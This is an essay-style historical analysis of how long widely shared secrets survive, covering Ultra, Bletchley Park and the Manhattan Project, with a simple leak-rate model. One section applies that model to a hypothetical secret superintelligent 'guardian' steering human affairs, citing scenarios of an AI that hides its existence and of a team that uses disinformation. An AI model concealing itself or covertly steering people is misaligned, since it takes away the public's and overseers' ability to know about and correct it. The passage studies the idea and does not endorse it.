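# How long secrets held by many insiders survive, from Ultra to the Manhattan Project

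## What does it take for a secret with many insiders to survive?

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States used the word Ultra for intelligence from deciphered enemy messages. Strictly, as a CIA review of a book on the subject explains, it covered only messages in high-level cipher systems. The British work was centred at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, which recruited thousands of people, according to the Open University. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was far larger. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a peak of 125,310 active employees, a figure taken from a once-secret report on the project's personnel.

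Ultra and the Manhattan Project both depended on the silence of many people, but they seem to have fared very differently. Ultra stayed out of public view for about three decades, until Frederick Winterbotham, a former Royal Air Force officer, published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project reported on it to Moscow while it was still running.

The contrast between Ultra and the Manhattan Project is less clear than it looks, because the two are judged on keeping secrets from different audiences. Ultra is known for keeping the public in the dark, while the Manhattan Project is known for failing to keep out a foreign intelligence service. But the Manhattan Project also kept its secret from the public rather well. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, Americans were astounded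 to learn of a secret operation with a labour force comparable to that of their car industry.

So the question "did it survive?" has no answer until someone fixes three things: what the keepers are hiding, from whom, and until when.

### What, from whom, until when

People can hide a thing's existence, its purpose, or only its details. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) builds on the distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what the boss said, faces a shallow secret. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and she cannot decide whether to look into it. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know that the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they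 know and how early they learn it.

He also points out that the depth of a secret varies with how broadly one describes it, which he calls the problem of specification. In his example, the atomic bomb, everyone expected a government at war to be developing weapons, but he supposes that hardly anyone outside the field could have expected a nuclear one. Ultra is similar. Few people after the war would have been surprised to learn that Britain had employed codebreakers, but the extent of their success caused a sensation in 1974. In *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, Deutsch found it astonishing in retrospect how little anyone had speculated about it.

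A project's details can stay secret after its existence becomes public. Six days after Truman announced the atomic bomb, the American government released the Smyth Report, a general technical account that, according to Atomic Archive, aimed to satisfy public curiosity without giving away any atomic secrets. The bomb's design remained secret after the report's release.

Who a secret is kept from matters as much as its content, and a state usually has several audiences at once. American special access programmes, which restrict military information more tightly than ordinary classification does, show how finely officials can divide those audiences. The Federation of American Scientists explains that officials may admit the existence of an "acknowledged" programme, while the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is classified. The Pentagon must report both kinds to Congress, but "waived" programmes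 are exempt from the normal reporting rule, and only eight senior members of the congressional defence committees may be told of them. The U.S. Air Force (2017) describes this group slightly differently in a policy directive, which lists the chair, the ranking minority member and the staff directors of the defence and intelligence committees, and lets the Secretary of Defense or the deputy approve others. Under either description, a few legislators may know about a waived programme that is kept secret from nearly all of their colleagues.

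A secret can stay hidden from the public for years after a rival government has learned almost all of it. A newspaper would normally print what it learned, but a rival has good reason to say nothing, since silence protects its source and keeps its advantage.

The last factor is the deadline. Pozen's test is whether outsiders learn of a policy while they can still influence it. He counts a hypothetical CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister as a deep secret even if it becomes public just after the killing, because outsiders learn of it too late to influence it. The Manhattan Project likewise had to stay hidden from the public only until the United States used the bomb. Ultra had two deadlines, because its military value against Germany ended with the war but Bletchley's recruits swore lifelong secrecy. Winterbotham's book broke that oath, which he had administered himself, as Campbell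 points out in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*.

The verdict on the same piece of history changes with the settings:

| What the keepers hid | From whom | Until when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the bomb programme | American public | First use, August 1945 | Held for most people; Truman then announced it |
| Work of the bomb programme | Soviet Union | First use, August 1945 | Failed while the project was running |
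| Allied success against high-level ciphers | The public | End of the war | Held |
| Allied success against high-level ciphers | The public | The recruits' lifetimes | Failed in 1974 |

### Workforce and insiders

Judging Ultra and the Manhattan Project by the size of their workforces makes their secrecy look more remarkable than it was. A secret project's workforce is everyone employed on it, while its insiders are only those who know enough to reveal the secret. Most workers in the Manhattan Project's closed cities did not know what they were working on, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, so they were not insiders. They were kept ignorant through compartmentalisation, the practice of giving each worker only the knowledge the job needs.

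Far more people can work on a secret project than know its secret. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, nearly four times the peak payroll, because so many workers at the big sites left and had to be replaced. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, and the operations attached to it employed a couple of thousand people at most. That figure is only a rough guide to the number of insiders, since some people at Los Alamos knew little and some people elsewhere knew a lot. But if the true number was close to 2,000, dividing the number of leaks by 485,000 would understate the insiders' leak rate by a factor of more than 200.

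Turnover matters for insiders too, because people who leave still know the secret. A physicist who leaves the site has to go on keeping quiet about the bomb, unlike a bricklayer who never knew about it. The relevant number is therefore everyone who has ever known the secret and is still alive, which will be higher than the current staff list suggests.

Who counts as an insider also depends on what the keepers are hiding. Most of the staff at Bletchley did not know what their colleagues in other huts did, and the rule of silence held even between husbands and wives who had met there, according to The Register's *Bletchley Park remembers 'forgotten genius' Gordon Welchman* (2015). Someone who handled deciphered German messages in a single hut could not have described Ultra as a whole, but knew enough to reveal that Britain was reading the messages, and so was an insider to that secret. An operator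 at a uranium plant who did not know what the plant made could not have given away the bomb.

### How secrets end

A leak is a revelation by an insider, either deliberate, as when a whistle-blower goes to the press, or accidental, as when an office releases the wrong documents. Espionage is a leak made secretly to a rival. Outside discovery occurs when people who were never told the secret work it out by observation, inference or investigation. Keepers can also end a secret by authorised disclosure, as Truman did, which is not evidence that anyone was indiscreet.

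These endings call for different evidence. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) modeled mathematically how secrets fail through exposure from within, whether deliberate or accidental. Estimates from that model don't cover whether an outsider would have worked the secret out anyway. But the two risks are partly linked. Pozen points out that members of a larger circle also communicate more, which gives outsiders more to glean, and that more people each hold a fragment and can compare notes.

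Some cases fall between the definitions. Winterbotham broke his oath, which makes his book a leak, but British officials had somewhat relaxed the ban on mentioning Ultra in the spring of 1974, so it was partly a disclosure they tolerated. A leak ends a secret only if somebody notices it and understands what it means. Gustave Bertrand had published a French book on Enigma, the German cipher machine, in 1973, but Campbell reports that it attracted little attention. Other writers had dropped hints whose meaning became clear only afterwards.

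### Counting in person-years

Machiavelli thought that a secret kept for a long time among many men was a kind of miracle. Grimes (2021) quotes him with approval in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Testing such a claim requires a measure that combines the number of insiders with the length of time they keep the secret. One such measure is the person-year, which is one insider keeping the secret for one year. If 100 insiders keep a secret for 10 years, they have kept it for 1,000 person-years, the same total as 1,000 insiders keeping it for one year.

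The leak rate, p, is the chance that one insider exposes the secret in one year. The survival probability is the chance that the secret is still intact after a given time. For 100 insiders over ten years, the survival probability is about 90 percent if p is 1 in 10,000. If p is 1 in 1,000, the same group would have one leak per decade on average, but it still has about a 37 percent chance of having none. Because a group with a poor leak rate can be lucky, one long-lived secret is weak evidence that its keepers were unusually discreet.

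This arithmetic simplifies by treating every person-year as equal. Grimes calls the process "memoryless", meaning that the chance of exposure next year does not depend on how long the secret has already lasted. But real insiders age, retire, fall out with their employers and write memoirs. Ten insiders over a century also add up to 1,000 person-years, but the original ten would have to be replaced, and each successor has to be chosen, told and trusted.

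A secret's survival also depends on who the insiders are. In Pozen's assassination example, the plot is fairly safe among intelligence officers, who share a background and work under strong norms of secrecy. If the agency lets in a handful of lawyers from the Department of Justice, whose first duty is to enforce the law, they may object, try to stop the plot and take their objections to other officials. Adding a few people of a new kind can affect a secret's chances more than adding many of the old kind, and an average leak rate doesn't reflect this difference.

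### A guardian that only its stewards know about

The same terms apply to a still hypothetical arrangement. A guardian is a superintelligent AI (one that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task) that steers human affairs for human benefit. Its stewards are the few people who know of it and oversee it. If nobody else knows it exists, it is a steward-only guardian. How long could such a guardian stay hidden?

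By the three-part test, this secret is about as hard to keep as a secret can be. The stewards would have to hide the guardian's existence from the public, rival powers and legislatures, with no date after which they could talk.

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* includes a "protector god" scenario. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises this as an AI that makes people happier while preserving their feeling of control, and that hides well enough for many to doubt it exists. The summary mentions no human stewards, whose involvement would create the possibility of a leak. In Tegmark's story *The Last Invention of Man*, published by Nautilus in 2017, a small team hides a powerful AI behind shell companies, and the engineers who run its data centres believe they manage ordinary commercial facilities. The team's sudden success still leads outsiders to speculate that it has strong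 AI, and the team responds with disinformation. Fiction is not evidence of how long such a cover would last, but the story shows how outsiders could discover a secret even if every member of the team stayed loyal.

Past secrets bear on the leak half of the problem because stewards would be people. Conscience, vanity, money and carelessness have all led people to reveal secrets, and there is no obvious reason why a secret about an AI would be exempt. But historians can study only the secrets that came out, which can make leaks seem more likely than they are. If there were 100 secrets, each with 100 insiders, and a true leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per insider per year, about ten would leak within ten years, on average around the halfway point. A researcher who knew only of those ten would count ten leaks in about 5,000 person-years and estimate a rate of 1 in 500, about twenty times too high,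 because she would miss the person-years from the 90 intact secrets.

Grimes concedes that relying on exposed cases may bias his estimated leak rate upwards, but he thinks the true rate is more likely to be higher than his estimate. One of his reasons is that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, which is weak evidence because Watergate is on the list only because it came out. His better reason is that he deliberately chose figures that make conspirators seem better at keeping secrets. For PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, he counted all 30,000 staff of the US National Security Agency as insiders, while granting that far fewer probably knew. Overcounting insiders lowers the estimated leak rate, while overlooking intact secrets raises it. Better records could correct the overcounting, but nobody can measure the effect of overlooking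 intact secrets without knowing how many are still being kept.

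## How did Ultra stay out of public view until 1974, and who knew earlier?

Ultra is one of the few long-lived secrets whose keepers left records of how they kept it. *Policing the Past* (Richard Aldrich, 2004) uses British government minutes and letters to trace the effort to conceal Ultra. That effort began before the war ended, and the officials who ran it did not expect it to work for long.

### What Ultra was and how many people knew

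The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a machine with a keyboard and a set of wheels, or rotors, that turned as the operator typed. The same letter therefore came out differently each time, and only a machine with the same settings, which the Germans changed daily, could turn the result back into German. The usual version used three rotors chosen from five and ten pairs of plugs, which by Deutsch's count allowed six sextillion arrangements (6 followed by 21 zeros). The navy chose from eight rotors and later used four at a time.

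Polish codebreakers solved Enigma before anyone at Bletchley did. David Kahn (1974), a historian of codebreaking, told the story in a review of Winterbotham's book. Three young mathematicians at the Polish cipher bureau found a partial solution in the 1930s and completed it with documents that French intelligence had bought from a German cipher employee. In July 1939 the Poles gave two reconstructed machines to the French and two to the British. So people in Poland and France knew from the beginning that Enigma could be broken, and Britain had no legal hold over most of them.

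At Bletchley and its outstations, electromechanical machines called bombes, named after a Polish forerunner, searched for each day's cipher settings. In *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, a review of Winterbotham's published book, Louis Tordella counted almost two hundred bombes in Britain by 1944, and more than a hundred of a more complex type in the United States. Tordella was a longtime deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the CIA kept his review secret until 1996. Once a bombe had helped find a setting, other staff deciphered the messages, translated them, worked out the abbreviations and allusions, and decided who should see the result.

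Published figures differ on how many people this work involved. Deutsch wrote that more than ten thousand people associated with Bletchley Park shared the secret in some manner. Aldrich refers to tens of thousands of intelligence personnel, but he includes those who worked on strategic deception, the organised effort to mislead German commanders about Allied plans. Totals also depend on whether they include staff at the listening stations, bombe operators and the officers who took decrypts to headquarters. Neither historian separates the insiders from the rest of the workforce.

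Hardly anyone knew the whole secret. Even Winterbotham, who was in charge of distributing Ultra to Churchill and to commands around the world, knew nothing of the technical side, according to Tordella. He was apparently unaware that the Germans sent their highest-level command traffic, including Hitler's messages, on machines other than Enigma. He also left the large American contingent at Bletchley out of his book, and Tordella wondered whether he had ever entered the working area.

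### Hiding the source while using it

A codebreaking secret is at risk every time somebody acts on it. The British usually knew the sailing times and routes of tankers carrying fuel to General Rommel's army in North Africa. If they had simply sunk one after another, the Germans might have asked how the British kept finding them. The wartime rules therefore had to control what outsiders could infer from Allied behaviour as well as what insiders said.

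The separation between huts at Bletchley limited what any one person could give away. Recruits also swore an oath of secrecy, and the Official Secrets Act made disclosure a crime.

Decrypts reached commanders in the field through Special Liaison Units, small teams attached to their headquarters. Tordella, otherwise a harsh critic of Winterbotham, gives him full credit for setting up this system. Bletchley enciphered its own messages with one-time pads, an effectively unbreakable method that uses each key only once. The unit delivered each report in a single copy, then took it back and destroyed it. Deutsch points out that, as a result, the files of armies and army groups contain no Ultra records. During the Battle of Britain, only a very few of the most senior English commanders knew that the decrypts existed.

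Commanders could act on Ultra only when they had another plausible explanation for what they knew. In 1940, decrypts often told Fighter Command in advance where the bombers were heading, but the Germans and most of the English accepted radar as the reason the fighters were waiting. At sea, a reconnaissance flight could serve the same purpose, because a crew that had seen an aircraft overhead had an obvious explanation for the attack that followed. Churchill called the decrypts "Boniface" so that any German who came across the name would look for a master spy. These covers were convincing partly because they were partly true. Deutsch notes that the other sources usually did contribute something, which is why historians find it hard to tell how much of a given decision was due to Ultra.

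The rules caused problems at home and with allies. Winterbotham claimed that Air Chief Marshal Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, lost his post because he could not cite Ultra to defend the decisions he had based on it. The British told the Americans about Ultra with misgivings, and never told the Soviet Union. They had learned from Ultra that the Germans were reading Soviet messages, so anything they told Moscow could have reached Berlin. They warned Moscow about German plans without naming the source, and Stalin paid the warnings little attention.

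The German navy had a similar secret and lost it through carelessness. It read British naval messages for years, while the Royal Navy ignored mounting signs that its ciphers were compromised. Then the German submarine command sent its U-boats a signal that revealed its information came from decrypted British dispatches. The British read the signal and replaced their ciphers. The Germans made the same mistake about Enigma, because they assumed an enemy would need years to work out a single setting. Ultra stayed secret during the war partly because of this complacency, as well as British discipline.

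### Closing the record after 1945

The end of the war put Ultra's secrecy at new risk because the defeated side's records were now open. Anyone who compared captured German and Italian documents with British ones might notice how quickly Allied commanders had reacted to enemy moves, and conclude that no spy could have told them in time. Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the main British forum for high-level intelligence questions, began to consider the problem in 1944.

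By July 1945 a special committee of the London Signals Intelligence Board, the highest British authority on codebreaking, had concluded that locking the papers away would not be enough to keep Ultra secret, since the public would soon want a detailed history of the war. It proposed that the government supply one by recruiting official historians, telling them about Ultra and ordering them to leave it out. Another body would check their work and the memoirs of senior figures. On 31 July the Joint Intelligence Committee told the Chiefs of Staff that the very existence of this intelligence should "NEVER be disclosed".

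Officials also burned many British records at the end of the war and locked up others. Deutsch found in 1977 that surviving Ultra staff took it as common knowledge that much had been destroyed in 1945 or 1946, though no one had said publicly what. Campbell reports that Ministry of Defence "weeders", the staff who sift old files, apparently destroyed irreplaceable Ultra papers later in the name of national security.

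The screening applied even to Churchill, who was writing his own history of the war. He did not need to be told to leave out Ultra, but he wanted to print his telegrams to Stalin and Roosevelt word for word. The codebreakers worried that this would give the Russians a "crib", known text that would help them break other messages sent in the same cipher. The head of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6) raised this with Churchill over dinner in June 1948. Churchill was not impressed by the argument but agreed to paraphrase.

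Most of the official historians of the war's campaigns were never told about Ultra. Michael Howard was told in 1958 and had to sign a document binding him to secrecy. The naval historians Stephen Roskill and Arthur Marder reportedly protested angrily against the restrictions, then accepted them. The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield came closest to a public warning in 1951, when he wrote that governments eagerly give historians the keys to every drawer but one, and spread the belief that the last one holds nothing important. Aldrich reads this as a comment on Ultra, though he says only that Butterfield very probably knew about it.

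Some insiders tried to publish before 1974, but officials blocked or cut their accounts. Ewen Montagu had run Operation Mincemeat, in which the British let a corpse carrying false invasion plans wash ashore in Spain. After Duff Cooper, a former minister, published a thinly disguised novel about it in 1950, Montagu spent months pressing the government either to prosecute Cooper or to allow Montagu's own account. *The Man Who Never Was* appeared in 1953, but it did not mention that decrypts had shown the Germans were deceived. In 1968 Donald McLachlan had to remove every reference to Ultra from *Room 39*, his book on naval intelligence, which came out with asterisks where the passages had been. Any leak rate drawn from Ultra is affected by this censorship, which accounts for part of what looks like thirty years of personal discretion.

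But censors read only manuscripts, and most of Bletchley's staff never wrote one. They kept quiet in private life as well, even when it hurt them. Gordon Welchman ran Hut 6, where his staff broke Enigma keys. His granddaughter told The Register that his first wife's military family believed he had dodged military service, which contributed to the end of the marriage. Friends accused younger men from Bletchley of the same thing.

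### Why the silence lasted so long

The best documented reason for the secrecy is the wish to protect methods. In the spring of 1945 GCHQ, the new name for the Bletchley organisation, argued that its techniques had to be preserved for use against "future enemies". The most obvious was the Soviet Union, which might have improved its own ciphers if it had learned how much the Allies had read. Tordella still held this view in 1974. He thought Winterbotham's book gave foreign governments an accurate baseline for judging British and American skill, and that some "lucrative targets" might now consider what modern computers could do to their systems and change those systems.

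This explanation is complicated by the American public inquiry into Pearl Harbor, which revealed in 1946, to London's dismay, that the Americans had broken Japanese diplomatic ciphers. That work, known as Magic, was a success comparable to Ultra. Any foreign government could now guess that machine ciphers were vulnerable, although it would not have known which machines, or how quickly the codebreakers could read them. Keeping Ultra secret still protected something after 1946, but less than before.

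GCHQ's other argument in 1945 was that if the Germans learned their messages had been read, they could say they were "not well and fairly beaten". After the First World War the German far right had exploited the myth that the army had been betrayed rather than defeated, and officials did not want to supply material for another such myth. Howard remembered that this fear was still current when he was let into the secret in 1958. The fear explains the first fifteen years or so of secrecy better than the last few, because GCHQ did not mention Germany when it listed its worries about an official history in 1969. Those worries were public appetite for more revelations, attention to its own peacetime existence, and the consent of the Americans.

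The most popular explanation for the secrecy, that Britain was still reading other countries' Enigma messages, has the weakest support. Kahn wrote in his 1974 review that after the war Britain seems to have gathered up as many of the tens of thousands of Enigma machines as it could find, and later sold them to emerging nations. Britain could "presumably" go on reading their messages, and these countries had only recently changed to new systems. Aldrich gives a similar account, in which machines in diplomatic use, especially in Africa, were wearing out by the 1970s, so the secret lost its value just as it came out. The timing fits, but Aldrich's source is a talk Kahn gave at a conference in 2002, so his account doesn't independently support Kahn's. Neither historian cites an official document for the story, which may well be true but should not carry much weight until one is found.

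Deutsch adds a diplomatic motive. British officials feared that Moscow, and Soviet sympathisers in the West, would see withholding Ultra from an ally as disloyal. The fear had some basis, since some Americans made similar complaints when the story came out in the 1970s.

The remaining explanation is habit, which is hard to prove because officials don't cite it as a reason in their minutes. The best evidence for it is that by 1969 GCHQ itself thought an official history need not cause trouble over methods, yet the secret was kept for five more years. The habit had some rational basis, since each exception to a promise of permanent secrecy may make future agents doubt an intelligence service's word. The MP Douglas Dodds-Parker had joined a forerunner of the wartime sabotage service SOE in 1938 on the assurance that nothing would ever be revealed. He was "a little disturbed" when the government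 published an official history of SOE in 1966, although he came to admire the book. Concerns about methods and Germany probably explain why the secrecy began, while the fear of setting precedents did more to keep it going in the 1960s.

### Who knew before 1974

Ultra leaked and was mentioned before 1974, contrary to the usual view. An online bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies at Exeter sums up that view in a note on a 1978 book: "Extraordinary; no leaks & no mention until 1974."

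The most serious leak went to the Soviet Union during the war. John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge Five ring of well-placed British spies for Moscow, worked in Hut 3, which turned decrypts into intelligence reports. MI5, the British security service, questioned him in the 1960s, and the National Archives opened more of its files in January 2025. According to *More Detail on Cairncross at Bletchley Park* (Sigint Historian, 2025), a blog post on the new files, his Soviet controller had encouraged him to join either the codebreakers or SIS. Cairncross claimed that the Ultra he handed over gave the Red Army a decisive advantage in one battle, which he first identified as Kharkov, though the better-known version says Kursk. He also said that his controller was annoyed when he moved to SIS, because the Hut 3 material was so good. The blog post gives a less flattering explanation, that Moscow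 already had Kim Philby in that part of SIS and did not need a second man there.

Cairncross's recollections under questioning are poor evidence about battles, but they leave little doubt that Moscow had Ultra reports from inside Bletchley. His position in Hut 3 was important because it gave him access to the finished reports. According to Sigint Historian, there were probably other Soviet sympathisers at Bletchley, but only people with that access could have passed on anything intelligible. Someone at an earlier stage could have told Moscow that the British were reading Enigma, but not what the Germans were planning.

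Cairncross, a Soviet agent, kept asking questions after the war. In the spring of 1949 he invited Henry Dryden, a wartime codebreaker who had stayed on at GCHQ, to lunch and asked whether GCHQ was doing as well with Soviet ciphers as it had with German ones. Dryden mumbled something about one-time pads. The answer would have been useful to the Soviets, because the British and Americans were then reading some wartime Soviet messages in the project later called Venona.

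The disclosures in print began in the late 1960s:

| Date | Source | What it gave away |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | John Cairncross, to Soviet intelligence | Ultra reports from Hut 3 |
| 1967 | Kozaczuk, *Bitwa o tajemnice* (Warsaw) | The Polish part in solving Enigma |
| 1967 | Kahn, *The Codebreakers* (New York) | That Enigma could be broken, with the credit given to the Soviets |
| 1968 | McLachlan, *Room 39* (London) | Asterisks where references to Ultra had stood |
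| 1972 | Masterman, *The Double-Cross System* (United States) | British control of German spies, with Ultra unmentioned but implied |
| 1972 | Wartime service records, opened in London | Passing references to "Most Secret Source" and "Boniface" |
| 1973 | Muggeridge's memoirs (London) | Hints |
| 1973 | Bertrand, *Enigma* (Paris) | The breaking of Enigma in detail |

Kahn's book shows that a well-informed outsider could come close to the secret without discovering it. He knew a good deal about the Enigma machine and reported that Soviet codebreakers had solved some of its messages by 1942. But he listed no British or American success against it, and in the one place he used the word Ultra, he seems to have thought it was another name for Magic.

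John Masterman, an Oxford historian, had run the committee that controlled captured German agents and used them to feed false reports to Berlin. His book never mentioned Ultra. But Campbell points out that a careful reader could have worked out that the system needed a reliable way to check what German intelligence believed in order to last, and only high-grade decrypts could have supplied it.

### Why the earlier disclosures changed nothing in Britain

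The Soviet Union kept the information from Cairncross secret, as a rival normally would, so British officials went on guarding Ultra from a government that already had some of it.

The secret survived Kozaczuk's book in Polish and Bertrand's in French partly because neither was in English. Readers largely ignored Kozaczuk's, and Deutsch blames the neglect of Bertrand's on the indifference of most Britons and Americans to anything not written in English. Over the years, a number of other books and articles, mostly French or German, had also claimed that Allied codebreakers changed the course of one battle or another. They tended to mix the claim with other sensational items of doubtful truth, so historians discounted all of it.

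The official histories helped keep Ultra secret because their accounts of the campaigns seemed complete, which gave historians little reason to look for missing files. Deutsch describes how scholars had felt able to allow for gaps in the record because they thought they knew roughly what was in them. The British press did not look very hard either. Many journalists had served in the war and tended to leave intelligence alone, and under the D-notice system newspapers voluntarily held back stories that officials said would harm national security.

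Nearly all the information needed to break the secret was in print a year before it broke. Comparing Bertrand with Winterbotham suggests that public attention depended heavily on who was speaking. Deutsch thought that Bertrand had left Winterbotham little to reveal, and was much more reliable on how Enigma was broken. But Winterbotham wrote in English and had held a senior British post, and his book had a foreword by Sir John Slessor, a former Chief of the Air Staff. The *Sunday Telegraph* printed long extracts on two Sundays in July 1974, according to Welchman's biographer, Joel Greenberg. Masterman's well-received book had also prepared readers to believe such a story. The difference in attention may also reflect what the two men wrote about, since Bertrand had little to say about the years after 1940, and Winterbotham tied Ultra to campaigns that British readers already knew.

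### How Winterbotham's book came to be allowed

By the time Winterbotham wrote, the government had already partly decided to release the story. In 1968 it cut the closure period for official records from fifty years to thirty, and it planned to open all the wartime files together in 1972, with a limited release of codebreaking records to follow. Also in 1968, Kim Philby, who had fled to Moscow in 1963, published memoirs that made SIS look incompetent. The Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, and the overseer of British intelligence, Dick White, wanted an official history of wartime intelligence to repair the damage. White thought the government might publish a history of what intelligence had achieved, but should not publish one of how it was obtained.

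Secrecy was also becoming difficult to enforce against people of standing. Masterman got round the Official Secrets Act by publishing in the United States. MI5 and SIS wanted him prosecuted because they feared that one revelation would lead to another, but his former pupils included the Foreign Secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home. Douglas-Home later recalled his reaction to the idea of prosecution: "Lock up the best amateur spin bowler in England?" Masterman was not prosecuted, and more revelations followed, as MI5 and SIS had feared.

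Meanwhile, the journalist Anthony Cave Brown had been collecting private papers since the early 1960s for a book on wartime deception. In 1966 a Cabinet Office official warned that he "needs to be watched like a hawk". Aldrich thinks Cave Brown had probably uncovered Ultra before Winterbotham made it public. Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies* came out in 1975, and Deutsch repeats a story that Winterbotham had promised to let it appear first. If Cave Brown had already uncovered Ultra, suppressing Winterbotham's book would have delayed disclosure by about a year.

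*The Rush to Transparency* (Schaefer, 2024) identifies three British decisions that ended the secrecy. The government proposed an official history in 1969 and agreed to it in 1971. In 1974 it acquiesced in Winterbotham's book and decided to release the decrypts themselves, with few exceptions. Many people inside intelligence opposed the book. Tordella thought it should never have appeared, but consoled himself that it was so bad and incomplete that it revealed less than it might have.

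Winterbotham's book still caused what Deutsch called the most sweeping sensation that any historical revelation had yet produced, because it seemed to call for immediate revision of almost everything written about the war against Germany. Scholars realised that they had often believed Ultra's cover stories, and Deutsch supposed that some official historians felt a little ridiculous. Winterbotham had written from memory and with a high opinion of his own role, and his mistakes led insiders who had kept quiet for thirty years to come forward and correct him. By 1988, according to Campbell, historians generally dismissed the forecasts of wholesale rewriting as an overreaction, although they agreed that Ultra had been decisive at several points and had shortened the war by many months.

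The rest of Bletchley's staff were still bound by their promises after the book came out. Hansard (1974), the record of Parliament, shows that on 13 December 1974 the MP John Biggs-Davison asked how far past and present servicemen and officials had been freed from their obligations since its publication. William Rodgers, a defence minister, answered that the Official Secrets Act and other undertakings still applied, and that anyone who wished to publish should consult his former department or the secretary of the D-notice committee. A former clerk could therefore still commit an offence by describing her own part in Ultra, even though a bestseller about it was on sale.

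### What stayed secret after 1974

The first decrypts became available in October 1977, when the new Public Record Office building opened at Kew. The naval decrypts for June 1941 to January 1945 alone numbered about 324,000. But the government released the results of codebreaking much more readily than its methods or anything from peacetime. In November 1977, the Cambridge historian Christopher Andrew complained in *The secrets Whitehall will not reveal* that officials would show him German messages from 1941 but not Russian ones from 1921.

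Details emerged more slowly about Colossus, the electronic computer that Bletchley used against the Lorenz cipher machine, which carried high-level German command traffic. The engineer Tommy Flowers had led its construction at the Post Office's research station. Kahn named Colossus in his review of December 1974 and knew that it was for machines other than Enigma. The computer scientist Brian Randell gave the first fairly detailed account of its construction at a conference in Los Alamos in 1976, as he recalls in *Ultra revelations*. Many technical details were still classified a year later, though Andrew thought Colossus was by then "about as useful to an enemy as a Spitfire". Andrew wrongly described it as a machine for cracking Enigma, which suggests how little even a specialist could find out. In 1988 the official files on Bletchley's wartime cryptanalysis were all still closed.

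White's distinction between what and how also affected Welchman, who felt able to tell his story only after Winterbotham's book appeared. *The Hut Six Story*, published in 1982, was the first book to give technical details of the Bletchley operation. The NSA and GCHQ pressured his publishers, who eventually withdrew it. GCHQ called him "a disastrous example to others". He lost his security clearance at the MITRE research organisation, where he had been working on American defence systems, and this ended his career in national security.

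## How did the Manhattan Project hide work done by half a million people?

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, had to hide whole towns, but only for the roughly three years until the bomb was ready, while the keepers of Ultra had to hide a stream of paper for decades. The largest towns were near the plants that purified uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and those that made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, the laboratory in the mountains of New Mexico, was much smaller.

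### How 125,000 jobs became half a million people

Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people worked on the project in all, more than were on its payroll at the June 1944 peak, because workers kept leaving and being replaced. In an average month, 20 percent of the construction workers at Hanford left, as did 17 percent of those at Oak Ridge and 6.6 percent of the staff who ran Oak Ridge's plants. At 20 percent a month, a crew of 1,000 needs 2,400 replacements in a year. At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one dismissed, and those who resigned most often gave illness as the reason.

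Nobody seems to have kept an exact count of wartime hires. The project's own records show about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein roughly reproduced this total by assuming that the project replaced 17 percent of its workers each month. He then subtracted everyone hired after August 1945. He grants that some people may have been hired twice, so the number of people could be lower.

Because of this turnover, hundreds of thousands of former workers went home during the war with stories about a huge, strange plant. Groves could accept this only because so few of them knew what the plant was for.

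### How many people knew it was a bomb

*Life* magazine reported that a few dozen men knew the full extent of the project, a few thousand others knew only that it involved atoms, and the remaining 100,000 worked "like moles in the dark". These figures come second-hand from 24/7 Wall St.'s *The 20 Coolest Facts About the Manhattan Project* (2025), which dates the *Life* article to before the bombings. That date can hardly be right, since wartime censors would have stopped the article. The numbers are best read as a journalist's guess.

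The project's badges provide a rough check on how many people knew its goal. Senior physicists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue badges and knew only what their jobs required. Even at Los Alamos, most residents did not know the final goal, according to *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013). It is therefore plausible that several hundred to a few thousand people knew.

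The higher end of this range is probably the better count of insiders. Newspapers had speculated about atomic bombs since 1939, so someone who knew only that the army was spending a fortune on uranium could have revealed the project's purpose. Even 3,000 insiders would be less than 1 percent of everyone who worked on the bomb.

### Compartments, fences and letters

Groves forbade workers to discuss their jobs with anyone except designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. The museum describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project. Henry Smyth, a physicist who ran two of its divisions, joked to the *New Yorker* that the rules did not allow him to talk to himself.

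Scientists resented these rules because they were used to solving problems by discussing them. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia where white-badge holders heard about the work's progress and problems. This openness, which applied only inside the laboratory, probably sped up the bomb's development, but it also meant that the people with the most dangerous knowledge worked under the loosest internal rules.

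To help keep the work secret, the army chose remote land for all three main sites, moved about 1,200 residents out of the Hanford area, and put barbed wire and military police around what it built. Even so, thousands of construction workers from around Santa Fe had worked at Los Alamos, and the laboratory's staff went into town to shop. A. J. Connell, who had directed the boys' school that previously occupied the site, said everyone in Santa Fe knew that some scientific project was under way. He said they lost interest after several months without learning anything more.

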